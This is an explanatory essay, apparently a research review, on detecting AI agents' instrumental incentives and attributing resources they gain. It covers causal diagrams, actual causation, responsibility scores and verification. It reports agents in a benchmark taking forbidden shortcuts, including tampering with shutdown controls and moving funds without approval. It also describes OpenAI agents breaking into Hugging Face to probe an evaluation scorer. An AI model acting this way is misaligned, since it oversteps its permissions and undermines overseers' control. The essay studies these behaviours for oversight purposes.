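If everyone is certain to have servers, the planner stops urging contractors. An experimenter might conclude that it had been urging them to rent servers, although its messages never affected whether they did.

### Early tests on a game and a language model

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. The coin is always at the far right in the standard training levels, and earlier researchers had found that agents trained on these levels learned to run to the right-hand end and ignored coins placed elsewhere. Such an agent still ran to the end when the coin was put directly in front of it, which all but guaranteed that it could have the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied positions stopped heading for the end once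 the coin was in front of it. By the behavioural definition, only the second agent had intended to get the coin.

The designers wanted both agents to collect coins, so analysing that objective would not have distinguished them. The paper notes that a full test would have to fix every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, and there are too many to check. The result therefore shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent's behaviour.

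The paper also includes demonstrations with GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. The paper presents this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

In another demonstration, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, which showed that it wasn't simply reacting to any mention of fruit. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey". Once it had achieved that intermediate step, it moved on, as the planner in version A would move on from the rental.

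The translation case is harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a dangerous text, and it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would acquire dangerous knowledge. The more natural explanation is that GPT-4 learned from the added sentence what the text was about. If so, the intervention changed what GPT-4 knew, when it was only supposed to fix an outcome. Ward and colleagues also consider that GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start, and that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. They think the test's conclusion might be correct in that case, but the test can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

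Telling the planner that the contractor has servers carries the same risk, because it also suggests that the contractor has money and is ready to start. The planner might stop urging for one of those reasons. A careful experiment would include messages that suggest money and readiness without guaranteeing the servers, such as one saying that the contractor has the money and staff but hasn't decided whether to rent servers.

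### Making the resource useless

The path from the planner's message through the servers to its utility has two links. Fixing the outcome cuts the link from the message to the servers. An experimenter can instead cut the link from the servers to the task, by making the servers useless and checking whether the planner still urges. The two experiments together can distinguish planners that neither could distinguish alone:

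| Why the planner urges | Contractor is certain to have servers | Servers are useless for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Servers help the task | stops | stops |
| It values the contractor's servers in themselves | stops | continues |
| Urging makes the contractor more careful | continues | continues |
| Habit | continues | continues |

These predictions assume that the planner believes what it is told and has only one reason for what it urges. If it continues despite the guarantee but stops once the servers are useless, it may not have believed the guarantee.

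*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varies usefulness in this way on a larger scale. Its benchmark gives language-model agents seven tasks in a simulated workplace, which they operate by typing commands. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud services are about to slow down because its budget has run short. The official procedure is to scale services back, ask for an extension and record the decision. The shortcut is to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. This would increase the resources of the team the agent works for, rather than the agent's own, but the agent makes the transfer itself and doesn't have to influence anyone. Other shortcuts involve tampering with shutdown controls or submitting a job under an account with a higher quota.

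Each task comes in eight variants that change one condition at a time, such as whether the agent is monitored or whether the rules allow the shortcut. The researchers ran ten models three times on each variant of each task, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked the final state of the simulated workplace to determine whether the agent had used the shortcut, and the researchers changed two of its labels by hand. They counted 86 runs (5.1%) in which the agent used the shortcut.

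To isolate the effect of usefulness, the researchers compared two variants in which the rules permit the shortcut, but it helps complete the task in only one. Agents used the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help. With 210 runs per variant, the published differences imply that agents used the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. Since the rules permitted it in both variants, a general willingness to break rules can't explain the gap. Most of the agents that used a permitted shortcut apparently did so because it helped.

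Blocking the official procedure had an even larger effect. Agents used the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when it could not succeed, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. This is close to a fix-the-outcome test in reverse, because agents used the shortcut more often once they could no longer complete the task without it. Telling agents that the task was critical did not change the rate. The researchers caution that the blocked variant also gives agents a way round the block, so the size of the effect is specific to these tasks.

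The figures combine all ten models. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used a shortcut. Each model had only 21 runs per variant, too few to say much about how usefulness affects any one model. Three tasks, including the one about budgets, account for 73 of the 86 cases.

Agents' records support the same explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models read the records of all 86 cases, without the agents' private reasoning, and then carried out a further model-assisted review. The review found evidence that the agent took a shortcut to complete the task in 83 cases. In 78 of those, the agent's own text linked the shortcut to the task, and in 74 the agent had tried the official procedure first. No humans validated these classifications.

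In a small follow-up, the researchers gave the two Gemini models an accepted way to report that they were blocked. On three tasks with the official procedure blocked, this reduced use of the shortcut from 13 of 18 runs to 4. A simple reminder to follow the rules reduced it by the same amount, without giving the agents a new way to finish. The first reduction therefore does not show that the agents had wanted an accepted way to finish and stopped using the shortcut because they now had one.

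The benchmark therefore provides evidence that a shortcut's usefulness for the task influences whether agents take it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that it records behaviour, not underlying goals, and they found no direct evidence that agents planned coherently against users' interests. No task required an agent to persuade someone else to acquire something, and the simulated workplace had no live users or other agents who could have responded.

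### Inferring motive from an agent's records

Investigators may be unable to run such experiments after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Decoder at first described the aim as stealing solutions to the benchmark. It also reported that METR, which evaluates AI systems, wanted investigations of such incidents to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

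In METR's own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the attack seemed primarily motivated by a wish to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. In a short summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that this was the most common reason in the agents' recorded reasoning. Other reasons included finding solutions to specific tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, so some agents did give access to resources as a reason.

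The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. These records provide much more evidence of motive than the break-in alone, which fits several motives equally well. However, an agent's stated reasoning may leave out a reason or include one that made no difference to what it did. Investigators could test this by telling the same model in advance how the scorer works and seeing whether it still attacks, but Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved.

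The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose errors they sometimes took a while to notice. One of the models they used for this analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved in the incident. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worried that it might have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The same bias could affect any investigation of motive that relies on a model's summary of another model's reasons.

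### Is there a fact about what the system wants?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no method can measure a system's goals objectively. They mainly criticise a 2024 proposal to score a system by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises a given utility function, but several of their objections also apply to tests of intention.

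One objection is that the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and each description can be split further. Similarly, when a planner urges a contractor to rent servers, its goal might be for that contractor to have them or for anybody to have them. Fixing outcomes can separate these two goals. If another contractor is certain to have servers that the planner can use, a planner with only the second goal will stop urging. But every experiment leaves some descriptions untested, and the analyst has to choose which ones matter.

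The paper also objects that causal influence diagrams assume a single agent, and that extensions to several agents need strong assumptions and quickly become too complex to compute. In the award example above, much depends on what the contractors expect. A fix-the-outcome test avoids some of this difficulty because the experimenter can observe how the planner responds without having to solve the game. The test still requires a guarantee that holds when the contractors have their own goals.

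An analyst could try to avoid these problems by looking for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They attribute this to the fact that networks can implement the same goal in many different ways. But the result is weak evidence against the method they criticise, because that method uses a model's internal activity while it runs, and their experiment used the raw weights of very simple networks.

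Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they propose observing agents in realistic simulations under varying constraints, without first attributing goals to them. A fix-the-outcome experiment also doesn't require assuming that the planner has goals. An operator can observe whether the planner stops urging the rental when the contractor is certain to have servers, even if "the planner intends the rental" is only a convenient summary of that behaviour. The operator can use the result to predict what the planner will do when a contractor already has servers, or when servers become available elsewhere. How far the prediction extends to untested situations depends on the model used to interpret the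 result.

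## How does finding an incentive differ from attributing resources actually gained?

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) can exist before anyone has rented a server. In outcome-based attribution, an auditor starts from a realised gain and works backwards to the decisions that caused it. After the rental, for example, the auditor would ask how many of the contractor's servers are there because of the planner's message. The auditor doesn't need to know what the planner was trying to achieve.

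### From the average effect to a single invoice

The simplest measure is a decision's average effect on resources, which for urging is seven extra servers in both versions of the example. An operator could estimate it without a detailed model of contractors by choosing between the two messages at random and comparing the rentals.

The average gain of seven servers does not show what caused a particular rental. Contractors rent ten servers or none, so no contractor gained seven. Hammond and colleagues follow Pearl in sorting causal questions into three levels, each needing stronger assumptions than the one before: predictions from observed correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a case whose outcome is known. The average gain is a second-level result, but an auditor who wants to know what caused the rental on one invoice is asking a third-level question.

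Attribution usually starts with the but-for test, a basic definition of causation in law, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the action. Urging a persuadable contractor, one that rents servers only if urged, passes this test because a plain message would have produced no servers. Urging a contractor that always rents fails it.

The auditor can't see the contractor's type, but the rental rules out the type that never rents. An urged contractor rents with probability 0.8, of which 0.7 comes from the persuadable type and 0.1 from the type that always rents. The probability that urging was necessary, given that an urged contractor rented, is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so urging accounts on average for 8.75 of the ten servers on the invoice. If the planner urges 1,000 contractors, about 800 will rent a total of 8,000 servers. Urging caused about 7,000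 of these rentals, and the other 1,000 would have happened anyway.

Unlike the 7, the 0.875 depends on the assumption that urging never puts anyone off. Suppose that 10% of contractors rent only if the planner does *not* urge them, 80% rent only if urged and 10% never rent. The rental rates are still 0.8 after urging and 0.1 after a plain message, but every urged contractor that rented did so because of the urging. An experiment with the two messages could not distinguish this population from the original one. From the rental rates alone, the auditor can conclude only that the chance lies between 0.875 and 1.

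### When more than one cause was enough

The but-for test gives an odd result when several causes were each sufficient. Suppose, in another variant, that two planners urge the same contractor to rent at the same time, and either message would have been enough. The contractor would still have rented if only one of the messages had been sent, so neither message passes the test, and neither planner seems to have caused the rental.

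A related problem arises when a planner has a fallback. Suppose that on Monday it urges a persuadable contractor to rent ten servers, and that it would send another message on Tuesday if the contractor hadn't rented them by then. The contractor rents them on Monday, so the planner sends nothing on Tuesday. Monday's message fails the but-for test, because without it the contractor would have rented the same ten servers after Tuesday's message.

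Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation, first set out in *Causes and Explanations*, deals with such cases by allowing the analyst to hold other facts fixed. In the current version, a set of actions is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The actions and the outcome both happened.
- The outcome would have been different if the actions had been different and certain other variables had kept the values they actually had.
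- No smaller set of actions meets the first two conditions.

The facts held fixed are called the *contingency*. For the planner with a fallback, the contingency is that it sent nothing on Tuesday. If we hold that fixed and remove Monday's message, the contractor rents nothing, so Monday's message is an actual cause. For the two planners, the actual cause is the pair of messages, and each message is part of that cause. Halpern observes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. Under the two earlier, less strict versions of the definition, each message is a cause by itself.

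Halpern also writes there that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the "right" one, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful. The definition can give the wrong answer when one agent reacts to another, a weakness that matters particularly for indirect resource acquisition. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) demonstrates the error with an example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or the victim's wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. Suppose the bodyguard chooses the water. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim survives. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as an actual cause of the death, even though the assassin would have poisoned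 whichever drink was left unprotected.

An operator who tries to limit a planner can also count as a cause of the resources it gains. Suppose the operator can block the planner's messages to one of two contractors. The planner sees which contractor is blocked and persuades the other to rent ten servers. If we hold the planner's choice of contractor fixed and move the block to that contractor, neither contractor rents servers. The operator's choice of whom to block therefore counts as an actual cause of the rental, even though the planner would have got around either block.

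Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, handles other counterexamples by adding a theory of what normally happens, which lets the analyst disregard far-fetched alternatives. That doesn't help here, because it would not be normal for the planner to write to a contractor it can see is blocked. If we disregard that possibility, neither the block nor the planner's message counts as a cause, even though the message clearly was one.

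Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic instead start from a but-for cause, which may be a set of actions, and divide it according to what each agent knew. An action is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined case, and part of the contingency if not. The planner's message passes the but-for test by itself, so the operator's block is not included in the but-for cause. For the planner with a fallback, Monday's message is the cause. Tuesday's silence is the contingency, because the planner stayed silent only as a result of already knowing about the servers.

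They tested how often the problem occurs in simulated play of the card game Goofspiel. By their criterion about information, in a version where the players took 12 actions in total, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly included at least two actions in most games, and the but-for test wrongly included at least three. Most games also had 13 or more actual causes, which would be hard for an investigator to enumerate by hand. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) describes a tree search for finding them.

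### How critical was each decision?

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility to distinguish decisive causes from barely relevant ones. The degree is 0 for anything that is not a cause and 1/(k + 1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six majority voters was decisive and has degree 1. In one won by 11 to 0, five others would have had to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies the same measure to a vote of 1,001 to 0, where each voter's degree is 1/501.

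Two planners each urged the same contractor, and each message would have mattered only if the other had been absent, so each planner has degree of responsibility 1/2. Degrees of responsibility are not shares, so this does not mean that each planner should be credited with five servers. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the unanimous one, so an auditor who treated them as shares of a gain could assign the same servers several times over.

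Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the rest have 0, but since none knows who has the bullet, each has degree of blame 1/10. Before it writes, our planner knows only that the contractor is persuadable with probability 0.7, so its degree of blame for urging the rental is 0.7. The auditor's 0.875 is higher because the auditor knows that the contractor did rent.

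A planner can lower its degree of responsibility by being more persistent. If it urges on Monday and has no fallback, its degree is 1. If its fallback was to urge again on Tuesday, the contingency also includes its own silence on Tuesday, and its degree falls to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues restore the degree to 1 by excluding an agent's own actions from the contingency. They also let the score reflect all the causes in which an agent took part, whereas Chockler and Halpern use only the cause that gives the highest degree. In the card game, correcting the causes that violated their criteria changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the scoring method. An operator who ranked AI agents by responsibility for a gain could therefore get a quite different ranking by using a different definition.

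### Effects that pass through other agents

An agent that acquires resources indirectly does so through someone else's decision, and a degree of responsibility doesn't show whether an effect came about that way. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of an action's effect comes from the way other agents respond to it. Its main example is a simulated hospital patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An AI system recommends one of eight treatments in each round, and a clinician can override it. If the patient dies, a different recommendation might look better in hindsight only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in.

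To isolate the part that runs through the clinician, the analyst compares three worlds:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and the analyst works out how everyone behaves from then on.
2. Everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI's recommendation and its later actions stay as they actually were, but the clinician behaves as in world 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between worlds 3 and 2. The older method of path-specific effects requires only two worlds. It blocks some arrows in the causal graph and leaves others open, but it can miss influence that builds up over time. For a clinician who looks only at the patient and ignores the AI's recommendations, the first path-specific effect considered is always zero, even though the AI's first treatment changes the patient's condition, which changes what the clinician does next.

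For each level of the clinician's trust in the AI, the researchers simulated 100 cases that ended badly. They looked for single actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8, and found 9,197 across all levels. At a trust setting of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so most of their benefit would have come through the clinician. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. The path-specific measure could still be positive in that case, which makes no sense because the clinician was doing nothing.

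These effects are counterfactual, so data on behaviour cannot determine them without a further assumption. The researchers assume *noise monotonicity*, which here means that the contractors can be ranked by readiness to rent. The readiest 10% rent after a plain message, and the readiest 80% rent after an urging one. So 10% always rent, the next 70% are persuadable and the last 20% never rent, as in the example. The assumption rules out contractors who would rent after a plain message but not after an urging one, so the probability that urging was necessary is exactly 0.875 rather than a range. In a second simulation, where the researchers knew the true model, assuming the wrong order could cause large errors. The sepsis results changed little under five other randomly chosen orders.

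The separate effects through each agent do not generally add up to the total. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) found discrepancies of up to 95% in a follow-up on the sepsis simulation, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They therefore divide the effect using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The analyst adds the agents one at a time, records how much each one changes the effect, and averages over every order of adding them. The scores always sum to the effect that runs through all the agents together. The rest of the total is the effect through the environment, calculated in the same way as Pearl's split between direct and indirect effects.

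In one simulated case, a different decision by the clinician would have saved the patient with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards and 0.446 from how the patient's condition would have changed. The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen the AI's responses should bear 73.5% of the blame, excluding the 26.5% that depended on those responses. They present this as a possible refinement of blame and did not check it against anyone's judgement of a real case.

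The researchers' other experiment shows that an attribution score can miss an agent's influence on where resources go. A language model gave instructions to two simulated robots that collected and delivered objects. When the researchers made one robot pick up a different object, the language model responded by sending that robot to a different destination. The language model still received a score of zero because it could not act on the environment directly, and all of the effect through agents was attributed to the robot that carried the object.

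A planner that works through a contractor is in the same position as that language model. Suppose an operator tells the planner to hurry, the planner urges a persuadable contractor, and the contractor rents ten servers. Without the operator's instruction, the planner would have sent a plain message and the contractor would have rented no servers. To divide the effect of the instruction, we first change only the planner's message and keep the contractor's rental as it was, which leaves the number of servers unchanged. We then change only the contractor's response, and all ten servers disappear. The Shapley value therefore assigns ten servers to the contractor and none to the planner. This is a reasonable account of whose action directly changed the stock of servers, but the wrong one for finding out who steered whom. For that, the auditor should examine the planner's message as the action.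 The message's total effect is ten servers, all through the contractor.

Both papers also keep every agent's policy fixed and change one action at a time. In the award example, this method would attribute nothing to the planner, because the contractors bought equipment in response to its award rule, not to any single award.

### Four cases

The following cases use the original planner and contractor, and the planner urges in each. Incentive analysis and attribution agree in only one of them.

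| Case | Incentive analysis reports | Attribution reports | What goes wrong if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, contractor rents only if urged | ICI on the servers, worth 0.21 | Ten servers, caused by urging | Incentive analysis gives no record of the gain, and attribution gives no reason for it |
| Version A, contractor never rents | ICI on the servers, worth 0.21 | No servers | Attribution overlooks a planner that will try the next contractor |
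| Version A, contractor always rents | ICI on the servers, worth 0.21 | Ten servers, not caused by urging | Incentive analysis could lead an auditor to blame the planner for the servers, and attribution could lead one to dismiss the planner as harmless |
| Version B, contractor rents only if urged | No ICI on the servers | Ten servers, caused by urging | Incentive analysis overlooks the gain, and attribution makes the planner look the same as in the first case |

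In the first three rows, the planner has the same policy, sends the same message and expects the same benefit, and only the contractor differs. Since 30% of contractors either never rent or always rent, an auditor who knew every contractor's type would find that the planner caused no gain in 30% of version A's cases. Anyone who used this finding to decide which planners to watch would treat identical planners differently because of the contractor each happened to get.

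Attribution also gives the same result in the first and last rows, although only the version A planner would stop urging if servers no longer helped with the task.

The table assumes that the auditor knows the contractor's type. With only the message and the invoice, the auditor would conclude in three of the rows that urging caused the rental with probability 0.875. That figure would be too low for the persuadable contractors and too high for the one that always rents.

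### What each method needs

Incentive analysis requires the planner's objective and a causal model, but it can be done before the planner acts. If the assumed objective is wrong, for example because the planner has come to value servers for their own sake, the result may be wrong too.

An auditor can establish that a planner's urging caused a rental without knowing the planner's objective, which helps when a developer won't disclose how it trained a system. But the rental must have happened, and the auditor needs records good enough to connect it to the planner's decision. If a contractor rents under another company's name, the auditor can't attribute the rental to the planner.

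The auditor also has to choose a baseline. If the baseline is silence, after which no contractor rents servers, the average effect of urging rises from seven servers to eight, and the chance that urging was necessary rises from 0.875 to 1. An operator who intends to hold anyone responsible should choose the baseline before the event, because afterwards each side will have reason to prefer a different baseline.

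Both methods need a causal model, but how detailed it must be depends on the question. The graph alone can show that there is no incentive, and a randomised trial can estimate the average effect. To say how much an incentive is worth, or whether one message caused one rental, the analyst has to know or assume how the contractor would have reacted to a message it never received.

### From an intended gain to a caused one

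Ward and colleagues link the two methods by proving that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They define an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it regardless of the agent's choice would remove the agent's reason for that choice.

The proof shows that the decision meets the three conditions for actual causation. The first holds because the decision and the outcome both happen. For the second, the guarantee applies only to a minimal set of settings, each of which fixes all the background factors. If the agent's alternative policy led to the same outcome in one of these settings, the guarantee would change nothing there and we could leave that setting out, so the set would not be minimal. The alternative must therefore lead to a different outcome in every setting in the set, which means the decision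 passes the but-for test. The third condition holds because there is only one decision, so nothing smaller could be the cause.

An agent therefore does not intentionally cause anything that would have happened under all of its policies. If a contractor always rents, for example, the agent does not intentionally cause the rental.

The converse fails because agents also cause side effects that give them no reason to act, such as the damage to Alice's car from Bob's garage fire or the persuadable contractor's rental in version B.

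The words "in the agent's own model" also limit what the theorem can establish. A planner that wrongly believes contractors respond to urging can act with the intention of getting servers but cause no rental. Ward and colleagues adopt several requirements that Hal Ashton proposed for definitions of intent in algorithms, including that intent should not depend on success. An investigator who shows that a planner intended a rental has therefore shown that it expected its message to matter, but would need separate evidence to show that the message did matter.

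An agent can even cause an outcome it wants without intending it. In an example Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but in his own model the pedestrian was somebody else, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

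### Should a resource limit count gains that nobody sought?

A limit meant to prevent harm from the resources themselves should also cover gains the planner did not seek. In both version A and version B, urging a thousand contractors leads them to rent 7,000 extra servers. The servers draw the same electricity, and anyone who later takes control of them can do the same things with them. A limit that covered only the gains a planner sought would not apply to version B. It would also encourage developers to argue about what their system was seeking, which is much harder to establish than the number of servers.

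There are serious objections to counting every caused gain, but they seem to me to bear more on how high the limit should be and which resources it should cover than on whether unsought gains should count. One is that useful advice often leads people to buy things. An assistant that helps a small firm grow will cause it to acquire computers, and a limit that counted these against the assistant would penalise it for doing its job well. Another is that the contractor made its own decision and may have been glad of the advice.

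An early-warning system has to work before any resources are gained. In version A, the first persuadable contractor the planner urges rents ten servers, so there is nothing to attribute until the resources exist. This may be acceptable if the contractor can simply return them, but much less so if one transfer could be large or hard to reverse. The wait can also be long. When only 2% of contractors have a credit line and the planner urges only those, it causes a rental in 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4% of cases. The chance of no caused rental among the first 100 contractors is then about 24%, even though the incentive was there from the start.

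But an ICI is a poor reason to penalize a system. When urging the contractor subtracts 0.30 from the planner's utility, the ICI is still present, but the planner leaves the contractor alone. An operator who treated every incentive as a breach would punish systems that had done nothing and would soon have too many warnings to examine. It makes more sense to use ICIs to decide which systems to test and monitor, and to enforce the limit based on the resources those systems actually gain.

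### Reporting both

A combined report would have a forecast, made before deployment, and an account of what followed. For 1,000 contractors whom the planner urges, it might look like this:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: planner's gain through the servers, per message | 0.21 | 0 |
| Forecast: extra servers caused by urging | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Record: servers rented after urging | 8,000 | 8,000 |
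| Attribution: servers caused by urging | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Chance that urging was necessary for a given rental | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Only the first row differs, but that difference affects what the operator should do. In version A, the operator can expect the planner to look for other ways to get contractors to rent if urging stops working. In version B, the planner would have no reason to, and the operator might prevent the gain just by telling contractors that the job needs no extra servers, which would leave the planner's success rate unchanged.

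The operator can also use the record to find a mistake in the forecast. If only 100 of the 1,000 urged contractors rented, the most likely explanation would be that contractors ignore the messages. The planner would then have no ICI on the servers, because its message could not affect them. If the planner kept urging contractors to rent, the operator would have to find out whether its model of contractors was wrong, whether it was repeating a learned behavior, or whether the message helped it in some other way, such as by leading to more careful work.

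When several AI agents took part, the report should give the total effect of each agent's own decisions next to any division of the gain between them. In the hurried planner case, the Shapley value alone would assign all ten servers to the contractor. But the total effect of the planner's message is also ten, so an auditor who saw both figures would know that the planner had obtained the servers through someone else.

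## How far can the diagram be trusted?

An operator needs a diagram to forecast a planner's incentives, and somebody usually draws it before the planner has sent any messages. The diagrams in the examples so far were correct by definition, but an analyst has to draw the diagram for a real contractor and may get it wrong.

### What a missing path guarantees

As proved earlier, the planner can have no single-decision instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a contractor's servers if a correct diagram has no directed path from its decision through those servers to its utility. The operator can rely on this without estimating any probabilities.

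Such a claim would suit the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a system with three components. A world model mathematically represents how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the planner, the diagram could serve as a very simple world model, and the specification could be "no ICI on servers that anyone else holds".

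The verifier would then have an easy job. It lists every node it can reach from the decision by following arrows forwards. If the servers are not on the list, the proof is complete. If they are, it lists every node it can reach from the servers, and the proof succeeds if that second list contains no utility node. Anyone can check either list by confirming that no arrow leads from a node on it to a node that isn't.

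The operator also has to choose the right specification. Version B, where the servers make no difference to the task, passes this one even though urging 1,000 contractors leads them to rent 7,000 extra servers. To rule out gains that the planner causes but doesn't need, the specification would have to forbid any path from the decision to the servers, and Version B would then fail.

Either proof is only as reliable as the diagram. The verifier can confirm that the diagram has no arrow from servers to success, but cannot confirm that servers have no effect on the task in reality.

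### How a diagram goes wrong

Suppose an analyst of version A, where servers help, wrongly believes that every task runs on the client's own machines. The analyst leaves out the arrow from servers to success, so the path test clears a planner that gains 0.21 through the servers, without revealing the mistake.

An unnecessary arrow can create a false alarm but never a false reassurance, because adding arrows cannot remove a path. A cautious analyst will therefore draw every arrow that might exist, but this soon makes the test uninformative. Suppose a planner has 100 suppliers. For 20% of them, the analyst can rule out any response to messages, and for 20%, chosen independently, any use for their resources. That clears 36 suppliers and leaves 64 to investigate, even if the planner has a real incentive to steer only three. Arrows between suppliers would add more paths.

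A correct diagram can also omit the resource. If the analyst of version A leaves out the servers and draws an arrow from the message straight to success, that arrow is accurate, since urging does make success more likely. But the test can flag only variables that have a node, so it cannot flag the servers. A certificate should therefore list the resources it covers. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that agency is also relative to the variables in a model. In their example, Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, and he then has no agency in a model of his lawn and sprinkler, though he can still walk around his garden.

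Merging variables can hide a gain too. Suppose the planner's message leads one contractor to take over ten servers from another, whose servers the planner cannot use. The total stays the same, so a diagram with one node for the total would correctly have no arrow from the message to that node. A diagram with a separate node for each contractor would show the path. If the analyst merges servers and staff into a single "capacity" node, the path appears, but they cannot tell which of the two the planner needs.

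A diagram drawn beforehand has no node for helpers that the planner creates or recruits during operation, such as the second robot in the corridor example. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams. The analyst could add a node for whatever future helpers might hold, but would have little basis for ruling out any of its arrows, so the test would nearly always flag it. Redrawing the diagram whenever the planner gets a new tool or partner would be more useful. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* might make this easier, because it defines models that can be assembled from parts, with some inputs left open. So far, its definitions cover only a single agent.

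Even a perfect diagram shows only whether a path exists, not how large its effect is. If servers raised the probability of success from 0.6 to just 0.601, the effect of urging through the servers would be worth 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007, compared with 0.21 in version A. The planner would no longer find urging worth its cost of 0.05, but the path would still be in the diagram.

### The same diagram with two meanings

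Two analysts can agree on every arrow in a diagram and still disagree about the incentive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives the example of a content recommender that is rewarded for the clicks a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. The published diagram has no path from the user's later opinions to the reward, so there is no ICI on those opinions.

However, developers often build such a model from past users' clicks. If people's opinions began to respond differently to posts, the click data would change, which would change the model's predictions and, after retraining, the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how its posts influence people, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign of goal-directed influence. If the developers had obtained the model another way, the recommender might not adapt like this, but the diagram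 would look the same.

The difference is visible only in the mechanised graph. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if none of the rule nodes this graph adds, other than those for decision rules, has an incoming arrow. In the award example, the contractors' decision rules adapt to the planner's, but in the recommender example the reward adapts, so an analyst needs to know how developers produced the planner's score as well as what the score depends on.

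### Why records of past behaviour may not settle it

Data on messages, rentals and outcomes may not be enough to determine the diagram, however many records an analyst has. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* compares two diagrams with the same decision, intermediate variable and utility. Only one has an arrow from the intermediate variable to utility, yet both give the same joint distribution under every policy. If the variable affects utility, there is an ICI on it, and only the diagram with the arrow shows this incentive.

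This could happen with a contractor that rents servers whenever the planner urges it to and never otherwise. If the task succeeds exactly when the servers are rented, every record shows either an urging message, rented servers and success, or a plain message, no servers and failure. The records would look the same if the urging caused success directly and the servers had no effect.

A second pair of diagrams in the appendix makes the same point about response incentives by reversing an arrow. If contractors' credit scores and credit lines always match, records can't show which causes the other. A planner that sees only the credit line would respond to a change in the score if the score determines the credit line, but not if the credit line determines the score.

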